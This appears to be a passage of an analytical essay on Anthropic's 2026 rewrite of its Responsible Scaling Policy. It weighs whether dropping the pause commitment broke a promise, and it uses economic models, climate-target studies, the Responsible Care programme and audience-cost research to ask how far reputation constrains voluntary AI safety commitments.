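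Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, and models used only inside the company if they could pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must report where its practices have departed from those it described in the previous report.

Anthropic must commission an external review of a Risk Report only when two conditions are both met. The report must cover a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic must also have redacted the public version so heavily that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a version with only the legally necessary redactions and may publish criticism. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust judges whether the public redactions are heavy enough to require a review. When it released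 version 3.0, Anthropic said that none of its current models required external review, though it was already running pilots.

Readers are therefore entitled to expect different things from different parts of version 3.0. The Roadmap is a statement of intention. The reporting rules are a policy, because Anthropic would break them if it went a year without publishing a Risk Report. The industry recommendations describe what Anthropic thinks is necessary but not what it will do.

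### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said in its announcement that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that a more powerful model is available by the time they end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to make a strong case.

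Anthropic also gave a political reason, saying that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that attention had shifted to competitiveness and growth. It doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone, and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but said that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

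The argument about competition in Anthropic's new policy explains why it dropped the pause. According to that argument, if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would decide how fast the field moved, and the one that had stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", and it rewrote the policy in advance rather than invoke its old escape clause. The difficulty of the highest requirements does not explain the change, because a company that can't build the required safeguards can still stop. Anthropic had written in 2023 that meeting the higher levels might require research breakthroughs, and the pause was its answer to that possibility.

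Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, instead said that the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not new to him. He also thought that a commitment to pause unilaterally had never been a good idea. That may be right, but it is a reason for Anthropic not to have made the commitment in 2023, and showing that a promise was unwise does not usually release the person who made it.

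### Whether the right to revise was always there

Karnofsky argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. He accepted that people could easily think the company was binding itself so that it could not change course later, and he held Anthropic responsible for that impression.

The documents support Karnofsky on the basic point, since version 1.0 included a procedure for updates. He also said the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones. This is accurate from October 2024, but it overstates the 2023 policy, in which the only such passage concerned an extreme emergency. He may have been recalling what he had meant these policies to contain, since METR's original proposal for them, which he helped develop, suggested a broader escape clause. He joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025.

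Karnofsky also rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise its policy at any time. He had started pushing for the new version in February 2025 and said the process was long and took a lot of effort. A year of internal work is some evidence that the text was hard to change. But Anthropic did not need agreement from anyone outside the company, including people who had relied on the old text.

### Whether the text committed Anthropic to anything

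Some of the argument concerns an older exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the sentence in bold, and said the critic had clearly not read the document. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause.

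After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the text stated its lines clearly, not that the lines could never move. That claim is mostly right about version 1.0, which placed the pause sentence prominently and defined the ASL-3 threshold in detail but left ASL-4 for later. Hubinger added that he had always seen such policies as a route to regulation, and that people should now have less confidence in that route.

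Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, replied that the critic had wanted to know when Anthropic would actually pause. Habryka thought this depended on whether the leadership still considered pausing a good idea, because if it did not, it would change the text. He argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at will.

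He is right that the text could not guarantee a pause, for the same reason that a freely revisable promise is illusory. But Anthropic had still committed itself to something. A company that publishes a policy and commits to recording every change before acting on it can no longer quietly ignore the policy. Anthropic respected that limit in February 2026, when it published the new version and its reasons before it reached the higher levels. Mowshowitz, who otherwise criticizes the episode harshly, gives Anthropic credit for this.

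Hubinger's defence also has a weakness. If a revisable text tells people only what the company's limits are today, pointing to it does not answer someone who doubts that the company will keep to them. Anyone who expects the commitments to force a pause is treating them as more than a description of current plans.

### What staff told people

Habryka's stronger evidence comes from conversations with Anthropic employees rather than from the policy's text. He said employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast. Some, he said, told him Anthropic was aiming for protection against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not achieve it. He was asking because he thought Anthropic had already gone back on an earlier understanding that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In almost every case, he said, the employees contrasted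 that vague understanding with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold them to.

Outsiders cannot check these private conversations, and Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. However, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, conceded much of the point. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that much of the text of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 does. Thomas called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and included himself among those who had acted poorly. He thought critics had taken Hubinger's remark out of context, but he expected that Anthropic's staff had sometimes used the policy to dismiss critics.

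GovAI reached a similar conclusion from outside: Anthropic gave the impression that the pause commitment was binding, and failed to correct it.

If Habryka's account is accurate, some of these conversations came close to promises in Scanlon's sense. The employees knew that he wanted assurance, tried to give it, and invited him to hold the company to what they said. But the board decides the policy, and an employee who sincerely tells a friend that the company will pause has no authority to commit it to that. Habryka might fairly say that this lack of authority excuses the company too easily, since it gained from its employees' assurances whether or not it had authorised them.

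Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, listed some of those gains. He argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disagreed about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that if-then commitments worked so that lawmakers would adopt them. On either account, some people probably took jobs partly because of what they thought the policy was.

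### Whether being right to change excuses the change

Several of the critics agreed that Anthropic should not have kept the old policy just because it had published it. Habryka called the policy "obviously unworkable". He wants Anthropic to stop scaling and argue for a general pause, but thought stopping because of the RSP would look like self-sabotage followed by an attempt to hold everyone else back. Mowshowitz knew of essentially nobody who thought Anthropic should pause purely because it had said it would.

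Anthropic could have kept the commitment and invoked the escape clause when the time came. GovAI thought this would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot, so it preferred an open rewrite. Karnofsky feared invoking the clause would teach other developers that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, though some developers may have learned the same thing from the rewrite.

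Habryka and Mowshowitz still thought that Anthropic should answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz argued that a company can be right to abandon a promise and still have to bear the consequences, including less trust in what it says next. He saw people's anger as what had given a revisable policy its force. Karnofsky wanted people to judge revisions on their merits, without presuming that it is bad to loosen a commitment. Otherwise, he feared, companies would be afraid to admit mistakes and would keep policies that do not work.

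These positions conflict less than they seem to. Karnofsky asks whether the new policy is better, and the critics also ask what Anthropic owed the people who had relied on the old one. If a friend promises to drive you to the airport but stays home with a sick child, you can think she decided correctly and still expect an early phone call, an apology and perhaps the taxi fare.

### Whether a reserved right cancels the expectation

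A company that publishes its right to revise a policy can say that nobody had grounds to expect the text to last. Hermle and Leicht drew that conclusion in 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would probably have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. On Scanlon's account, Anthropic made no promise to people like these, because it never succeeded in assuring them. A reserved right to revise that both sides understand can prevent a promise, because the speaker openly declines to give the assurance that a promise requires.

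Reserving the right to change a commitment in writing becomes a problem when the speaker also encourages people to believe that the right will rarely matter. Suppose a lease lets a landlord end the tenancy at any time, but he tells the tenant he would do so only in an emergency, and watches her pay for a new kitchen. If he asks her to leave the next spring because rents have risen, the lease may protect him in court, but it does not show that her expectation was unreasonable, because he created it.

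Anthropic's position in 2023 was similar. It reserved a right to revise but told readers to expect mostly small revisions, with a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency. Read strictly, that was a forecast and did not limit the board's power. But someone who read the whole document carefully, including the part about amendments, could reasonably have concluded that ordinary competition would not be enough to end the pause commitment. After October 2024 a careful reader should have concluded otherwise, because the broader escape clause had been published. Anyone who started relying on the pause after that has a weaker complaint, although the summary still suggested that ordinary competition would not end it.

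Because Anthropic reserved the right to revise its policy, readers probably could not hold it to pausing whatever happened. Its published text never made a promise that only readers could release it from. But they were still owed fair warning of a change, and Anthropic gave less than it could have. Thomas said that a wide range of staff could see discussion of something like the new approach by January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published version 2.2 with the old description of the pause commitment in its first sentence. The discussion did not mean Anthropic had decided, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before its release. But staff could read drafts for at least three months before that, while the public first saw the text on the day it took effect.

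No model had triggered a pause, so the loss was like that of a homeowner whose insurer cancels her fire cover before any fire. With notice, she could have looked for another insurer. A published draft would have given job applicants, competitors and officials a similar chance to adjust.

After the rewrite, people also argued about what to call the new undertakings. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic "is committed" to reporting on certain internal models, Habryka objected to the word. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", and Mowshowitz preferred "intending" because he thought version 3.0 contained "no commitments, only statements of intent". His description fits the Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic could abandon without breaching its policy, but not the Risk Reports, which it could stop publishing only by breaching the policy or publicly rewriting it.

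## Reputational costs

The reputational cost of breaking a commitment is the future gains a company loses because others trust it less. For example, anyone who thinks Anthropic went back on its word in February 2026 can trust it less from then on. Defenders of revisable commitments base much of their case on this cost. An AI company deals repeatedly with customers, governments and business partners, and it wants them to renew their contracts, consult it about new laws and believe its claims about its next model. If it breaks a commitment today, they may treat it worse later, and a company that foresees this may keep a commitment that nobody can enforce. People may also punish a company simply for being inconsistent, but that is a separate cost.

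On this view, the company's future dealings constrain it even though the text can't, so the strength of the reply depends on how much those dealings are worth.

### When keeping a commitment pays

Suppose reneging brings a one-off gain, G, such as the profit from releasing a model that the commitment would have held back. Trust is worth V a year to the company, in larger contracts or gentler treatment by officials, and if the company reneges it loses all of this from next year onwards. The company also discounts future money by a factor of d a year, so at d = 0.9, a loss of 100 next year counts as 90 today, and a loss of 100 the year after counts as 81.

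The lost trust therefore costs dV for the first year, d²V for the second, and so on. The whole series adds up to d/(1 − d) times V, so the company does better by keeping its word if

G < d/(1 − d) × V

Suppose, for illustration, that the gain from reneging (G) is 1,000 and the yearly value of trust (V) is 150. If the discount factor (d) is 0.9, the company would lose 150 × 9 = 1,350 by reneging, so it keeps its word. If d is 0.8, it would lose only 150 × 4 = 600, so it reneges. With these figures, the company keeps its word only if d is above about 0.87.

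The formula also assumes that nobody ever forgives the company. If a good explanation preserves 40% of the trust, the loss at d = 0.9 falls from 1,350 to 810 and the company reneges. Preserving a little over a quarter of the trust would be enough to change the decision. Forgetting also reduces the loss. If people withdrew all their trust and later restored it, they would have to wait thirteen years before restoring it to make reneging unprofitable.

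Karnofsky asks people to judge revisions on their merits, which seems fair, since some revisions are improvements. But a company that breaks a commitment for money will also offer an explanation, and the more readily people accept explanations, the less a company has to fear for its reputation. It would help if people gave more credit to reasons they can check. An outside biologist with the data could check Anthropic's claim that a long laboratory trial had ambiguous results, but nobody can check what would have happened to the field if Anthropic had stopped.

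### Whether the people who pay care

Breaking a safety commitment does a company serious reputational harm only if people with money or power over the company care about the commitment. Customers care whether a model works and whether it keeps their data safe. A commitment to hold back a dangerous model mostly protects other people, and a model that could help terrorists may still be very useful to customers such as accountants.

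Anthropic has told investors that it believes "the market will reward" trustworthy AI, but that the returns on its safety spending are unclear (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). It also warned that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks too (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). These warnings are weak evidence, because companies going public list almost anything that might go wrong. They also mostly concern safety failures, and a company can loosen its framework for years before a failure occurs.

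Corporate climate targets offer a better test, because companies choose them voluntarily and can drop them at will. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms that had set emissions targets ending in 2020. They used firms' reports to CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures, and kept only targets that covered most of a firm's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. By 2021, 633 firms had met their targets and 88 had missed them. The other 320 had stopped reporting on their targets without disclosing the outcome.

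Missing a target is like breaching a commitment, and letting a target disappear is like rewriting a commitment without announcing it. Some of the 320 firms whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones. But the researchers calculated that, of the firms in this group that had promised an absolute cut, 63% would have missed it.

The researchers then looked for penalties in share prices and trading volume in the three days around the release of the results. They also compared firms that missed their targets with firms that met them, before and after 2020, on shareholder proposals, the tone of environmental news and environmental ratings. They found no statistically significant penalty on any of these measures. The only exception in their further tests was that firms missing unambitious targets received lower scores from one rating agency. Firms' media coverage and ratings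 had improved when they first announced their targets, so a firm could benefit from making a commitment, generally without a detectable penalty for missing it.

One reason is that hardly anyone knew. The media covered only three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the failing firms, and 26 of those firms acknowledged the failure. In the invented example, if a company had a three-in-88 chance of being noticed, its expected loss would fall from 1,350 to about 46.

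Firms that did attract notice seem to have fared worse. After headlines about their missed targets, shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell by 5.8% and 4.2% more than market movements would have predicted, over roughly two weeks, and both firms faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases can't establish a pattern. But the media learned of all three failures they covered from the firms' own admissions, and Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish honest firms more than those that stay quiet.

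The study is an imperfect guide to AI companies. With only 88 failures, it could have missed a modest penalty. The pandemic also gave firms an excuse, although excluding the hardest-hit industries did not change the result. AI companies are few and famous, and specialists read each new version of their frameworks, so a published rewrite is much less likely to go unnoticed than a missed emissions target. It is harder to say whether the people who notice are the companies' customers.

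Investors may even dislike a credible promise. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), by the same researchers, used generative AI to identify 2,417 announcements. Share prices fell on average when firms announced targets, and fell further when the announcement was more credible. The firms whose prices fell most later cut their emissions more. Investors apparently recognised the serious promises and treated them as costs. If they think the same way about AI, a company's shareholders might welcome the end of a commitment to pause, and any reputational cost would have to come from other people.

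Governments are the most likely candidates. The researchers suggest that firms keep setting climate targets partly because the targets will benefit them once climate regulation arrives. An AI company that expects strict rules might value the trust of the officials who will write and apply them. If it expects no such rules, the part of V that comes from their trust is close to zero.

### Whether the alternatives look better

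Customers punish a company by going elsewhere, so the punishment depends on their alternatives. Someone who left Anthropic because it had dropped its pause commitment would find that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept much the same freedom. A customer might reasonably think less of Anthropic and still rank it first for safety. V measures only the business that would leave, which may be much less than customers' disappointment suggests.

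Reputation constrains a company even less if outsiders don't distinguish it from its rivals. The American chemical industry had this problem in the 1980s, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

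In October 1989 the industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it decided by how much. It also graded its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

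*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. It used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

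Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, non-members increased their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. Members also fell slightly behind on the measure that adjusts for size and line of business, but that gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The data are therefore much better evidence that the programme did not help than that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

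King and Lenox thought membership could act as a smoke screen, because it made careful and careless firms look alike. They also described the industry's standing with the public as a "reputational commons", a resource that all the firms shared and any of them could damage. In the invented example, if five companies shared one reputation equally, the one that reneged would bear only a fifth of the loss, or 270 instead of 1,350. The other four would bear the rest, even though they had not reneged.

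Anthropic warned of a similar danger in its prospectus, saying that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, as reported in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic probably has more of a reputation of its own to lose than a typical member of Responsible Care had, because there are far fewer leading AI developers than chemical manufacturers and it has spent five years presenting itself as the careful one. But an accident at another company could still take away much of that reputation, and that prospect weakens Anthropic's incentive to protect it.

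Industry codes have done better where an outside body could punish a firm. King and Lenox compared the chemical programme with one set up by American nuclear operators, which had a good record of reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear programme involved far fewer companies, regulation had dampened competition between them, and a government regulator backed up the industry's own inspectors. The inspectors twice passed their findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

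Responsible Care later changed as well. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that an industry representative answered the researchers' criticism by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. Embarrassment did some good, but it took more than a decade and worked by bringing in outside checks. King concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of regulation.

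### What a race does to the discount factor

The discount factor reflects both a company's patience and the chance that it will still be able to benefit from its reputation. Suppose the company values next year's money at 95% of this year's, but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a rival will leave it so far behind that its reputation no longer matters. Its discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and its loss from reneging is about 884, too small to outweigh a gain of 1,000.

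A race also increases what a company can gain by weakening its commitments. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his analysis of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this will see a long delay as a threat to its survival, and it must survive to benefit from a good reputation.

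However, the company's growth gives it more reason to keep its word, because its future dealings become more valuable. In the example, if the value of trust rises by 15% a year, the loss at d = 0.8 is 1,500 instead of 600, and the company keeps its word. (This assumes that the growth never stops, which overstates the effect.) The people in charge may also expect to stay. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of shares will let Anthropic's founders largely run it indefinitely. A founder who expects to be there in fifteen years has more reason to protect the company's reputation than a hired executive who expects to leave in two.

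Reputation constrains people least in a deal that both sides know is their last, because neither has future dealings to protect. Leading AI companies say that their technology may soon transform the economy or cause a catastrophe. An executive who believes that one model will permanently decide who leads the field could treat its release almost like a last deal. A commitment to hold back dangerous models covers exactly that release, so a company's excellent record of keeping smaller commitments may be weak evidence of whether it would keep this one.

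### Anthropic's results after the rewrite

Anthropic's business grew rapidly after the February rewrite. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 1,300% more than a year earlier, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, according to the Khaleej Times's *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Revenue was therefore about $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the rewrite. The number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 by the end of September.

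In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83, and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock-market debut. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed 17% higher.

These results rule out the possibility that the rewrite damaged trust in Anthropic so badly that customers and investors deserted it. They can't show that the rewrite did the company no harm, because nobody knows how it would have done under the old policy. Growth this fast could also hide a real loss. If the rewrite had driven away 3% of third-quarter revenue, revenue would have grown by about 52% without the rewrite instead of 47%, and no one would have spotted the difference from the accounts.

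Customers also had other reasons to come and go. Much of the growth came from Claude Code, a tool that writes software, and programmers can judge its work every day. Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, which a critic of the rewrite might cite, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. He also mentions problems over data retention and claims that summer is a slow season. If he is right, customers are quite willing to leave Anthropic, and they do so because of the product.

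The share price is even weaker evidence of what the rewrite did to Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic was a private company in February, so it had no daily share price that could drop at the news. By November, investors had known about the new policy for almost nine months and were reacting to other things. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers put the company's fair value at up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and discussions moved to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index fell by 6.4% on 5 November. Even a reputational cost of $20 billion would be undetectable among changes of that size.

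Investors may also have liked the rewrite, since a company that has dropped a commitment to pause is less likely to stop selling new models. The price would then reflect both a gain from the extra freedom and a loss of trust, and nobody could separate the two. Officials who trust Anthropic less would not affect its revenue until they wrote a rule or awarded a contract. Customers who have seen only a change of text might react quite differently if the company used its new freedom and something went wrong.

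Anthropic now has a daily share price, so if it loosens its framework again, researchers could measure the market's reaction in the days around the announcement, as Jiang and colleagues did with climate targets. A fall would be good evidence of a reputational cost, but a rise would be harder to interpret because it could mean that nobody minded or that shareholders had been hoping for the change.

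## Audience costs

People may punish a company for going back on a safety commitment even if its customers stay and its share price rises. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost, a concept from the study of international crises. Defenders of revisable commitments rely on it when they argue that a public promise is hard to abandon even if nothing legally prevents it.

### Threats made in public

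The main source is Fearon (1994), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, which models a crisis in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses whatever the dispute was about, whether or not he said anything beforehand. If he made threats in public, he also suffers an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on.

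Suppose a leader would lose 10 by going to war and 6 by letting an invader keep a neighbouring province, so he would not fight. If he has publicly threatened to fight, he may also lose support among voters for backing down, which is called an audience cost. With an audience cost of 5, he would lose 11 by backing down, so he fights. An invader who knows this may withdraw. With an audience cost of 3, he would lose only 9 by backing down, so his threat would be a bluff. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is always less likely to back down.

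Reputational and audience costs often occur together, but they work differently. A reputational cost depends on what people expect a speaker to do next. A bank that charges a past defaulter a higher interest rate, for example, is protecting itself against another default and need not be angry. An audience cost depends on people objecting to the reversal and being able to do something about it. Voters who throw out a politician for breaking a tax pledge are punishing the broken promise, and some of them may even think the tax was a good idea.

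### What the experiments found

Audience costs are hard to observe, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid threats they might have to abandon. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) avoided this problem by putting experiments into public opinion surveys. Participants read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the US president says from the start that America will stay out. In another, he threatens to push the invaders back and then does nothing. The invasion succeeds in both versions, so any difference in approval comes from the broken threat. Tomz found a penalty across a wide range of conditions, which was especially clear among politically active citizens.

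A president also has some control over the size of the penalty. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager reports experiments in which rhetoric alone changed it.

A safety commitment is more like a promise of restraint than a threat. *Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested how people react when a president goes back on either one. Some participants read about a president who threatened to fight and then stayed out, and others about one who promised to stay out and then joined the war. Both presidents lost support, but the one who abandoned a threat lost more. If the public reacts to companies in the same way, a developer that promised to hold back and then went ahead would lose some support, though less than experiments on empty threats might suggest.

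The speaker's explanation also matters. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Levendusky and Horowitz used a similar crisis and found that the penalty was much smaller when the president justified his retreat by citing new information. Levy and colleagues repeated the test and found that the public treated new information differently for the two kinds of reversal, which partly explained why one was penalized more than the other.

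Audiences seem to be less forgiving of a reversal when the original position was a moral one. In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (2017), Kreps, Laurin and Merritt combined fifteen studies with 5,552 participants, who read about leaders changing a position they had taken on moral or practical grounds. Participants thought the leaders who had claimed moral grounds were more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support. The effect was stronger among participants who disliked the new position, but it persisted among those who fully agreed with it.

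On policy questions, by contrast, whether people agree with the policy seems to matter a good deal. *Promises or Policies* (Chaudoin 2012) used trade agreements to test whether people care more about a leader's consistency or about the policy itself. People who already had a view on trade reacted only mildly to a broken agreement, while people without a view reacted much more strongly.

### Why some political scientists doubt the theory

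Participants in these surveys read a few sentences about an imaginary president, and the text tells them plainly that he broke his word. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the same penalty in real crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They gave four reasons:

1. Leaders avoid threats that would commit them unambiguously.
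2. The public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said.
3. The public cares about the country's honour whether or not the leader has made a threat.
4. The authoritarian governments that receive the threats do not see the domestic politics behind them in the way the theory requires.

They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to fight. Where audience costs did appear, the public already favoured a hard line and had usually pressed the leader to make the threat. This makes it difficult to tell whether people were angry about the unfulfilled threat or the soft policy.

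Leaders can avoid audience costs by making vague threats or by interpreting clear ones narrowly, and AI companies can do the same with safety commitments. President Eisenhower's administration promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which left it free to do almost anything. Leaders who want to escape a clearer threat can say that it did not cover what the opponent did, or that some lesser measure has already fulfilled it. OpenAI and xAI both used the first of these excuses when they argued that parts of their safety frameworks did not apply to a model they were releasing.

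Researchers still disagree about audience costs. Eighteen years after Fearon's article, Gartzke and Lupu wrote in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* that there was no compelling evidence for or against his argument. A later study, described by one of its researchers in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva), found that earlier work had overestimated audience costs, because people care more about whether a leader seems competent than about how well he protects the nation's reputation.

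### Who is watching an AI company

An AI company faces an audience cost only if someone notices that it has gone back on a commitment, objects, and can withhold something the company wants.

People often don't notice when a company changes a safety commitment. *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places* (Baum and Potter, 2013) argues that audience costs make a leader credible only if citizens can learn about the leader's failures, and that countries differ in this partly because of how many major parties they have. An opposition party gains by publicising the government's broken promises. An AI company's rivals have less to gain from publicising its changes, since they have reserved the same freedom to rewrite their own frameworks. That leaves the task to journalists and a small number of specialists who read the documents.

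The people who notice that a company has dropped a commitment usually have little power over it. Voters can remove a president, but most of an AI company's critics cannot remove its chief executive, and at Anthropic the founders will keep much of the control. Some political scientists argue that even a dictator can face audience costs if the people around him can act together against him and foreigners can see this. The equivalent group at a company would be its directors, largest investors and senior staff. They have power over the company, but many of them also gain when it drops an expensive commitment.

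Outside critics can withhold belief, advice and approval. Habryka argued that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had given Anthropic's employees "social license" to work there and had stopped people from bothering them about it. Someone who approved of a friend's job at Anthropic because of the RSP could later stop approving. This would hurt the friend more directly than the company, which would be affected mainly if recruits or officials listened to the same critics.

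Karnofsky says he never needed the commitments to be ironclad. From the beginning, he had counted on something like an audience cost, expecting companies to work to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they had publicly associated with safety. He describes this happening on a small scale after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. When colleagues proposed changing the filters or exempting a customer, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is one insider's recollection, but it concerns ordinary decisions that outsiders would never have seen, and nobody had to impose a penalty.

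### The reaction to Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's rewrite drew press attention, partly because the company announced it and its officials talked to TIME about it. TIME reported that Anthropic was dropping "the central pledge of its flagship safety policy", and the Wall Street Journal said "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". According to Mowshowitz, almost all mainstream coverage treated the change as a retreat from core safety promises. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, denied that it was "any kind of U-turn".

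The press judged Anthropic by a simpler promise than the one it had published. Sarah Myers West, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, said that if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". This fairly summarises the 2023 version of the promise but leaves out the 2024 escape clause and Anthropic's right to amend it. If people punish a company for breaking the promise they remember, qualifications in the text protect it less than its lawyers might expect.

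Anthropic mainly lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely. Ruben Bloom said that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 to worry less because the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. The RSP later became the reassurance, he said, until it "caved" too. One reader of Mowshowitz's post no longer took anything the company published at face value and preferred to expect the worst and be pleasantly surprised.

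Some of this was reputational cost, since these observers were revising their forecasts. An audience cost requires people who object to the reversal itself. Habryka and Mowshowitz did, even though neither wanted Anthropic to pause merely because of the old policy. Their reaction resembles what Kreps, Laurin and Merritt found among participants who agreed with a leader's new position, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that audiences care only about policy. Otherwise the episode fits Snyder and Borghard's account rather well, because most of the anger came from people who had already wanted a cautious policy.

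The critics were also divided. The researcher known as davidad wrote that voluntary slowdowns no longer made sense in 2026 and that Anthropic was "doing good". Anthropic lost nothing with people who agreed, because they had no reason to punish it.

The reader who had stopped trusting Anthropic also complained that safety-minded people were punishing it for breaking promises more than they punished OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety". Nobody has measured this, and the description of OpenAI is unfair, since the company publishes a safety framework. But the complaint matches the effect Tomz measured, in which the public thinks less of a president who lets a country fall after promising to save it than of one who lets it fall without having promised anything. If Anthropic and a rival that promised less both go ahead with a risky model, Anthropic's audience cost is how much worse people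 treat it for having promised more.

Harsher treatment may have other explanations. Many of the critics know people at Anthropic and may think it listens to them, so they would direct their complaints there even if it had promised nothing.

A company goes back on a commitment only if it expects to survive the consequences. The reaction in February 2026 therefore shows what happened when a company judged the penalty bearable, but not how many commitments companies have kept because they judged the penalty too high. Similarly, a list of broken threats would leave out the threats that leaders were too cautious to make.

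### The incentive to promise less

A company can avoid audience costs by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. Suppose a strict pledge earns a company goodwill worth 5, a vague pledge earns 3, and making no pledge earns nothing. Breaking the strict pledge would carry an audience cost of 15, while breaking the vague one would carry a cost of only 2, because the company could claim that it had not broken it.

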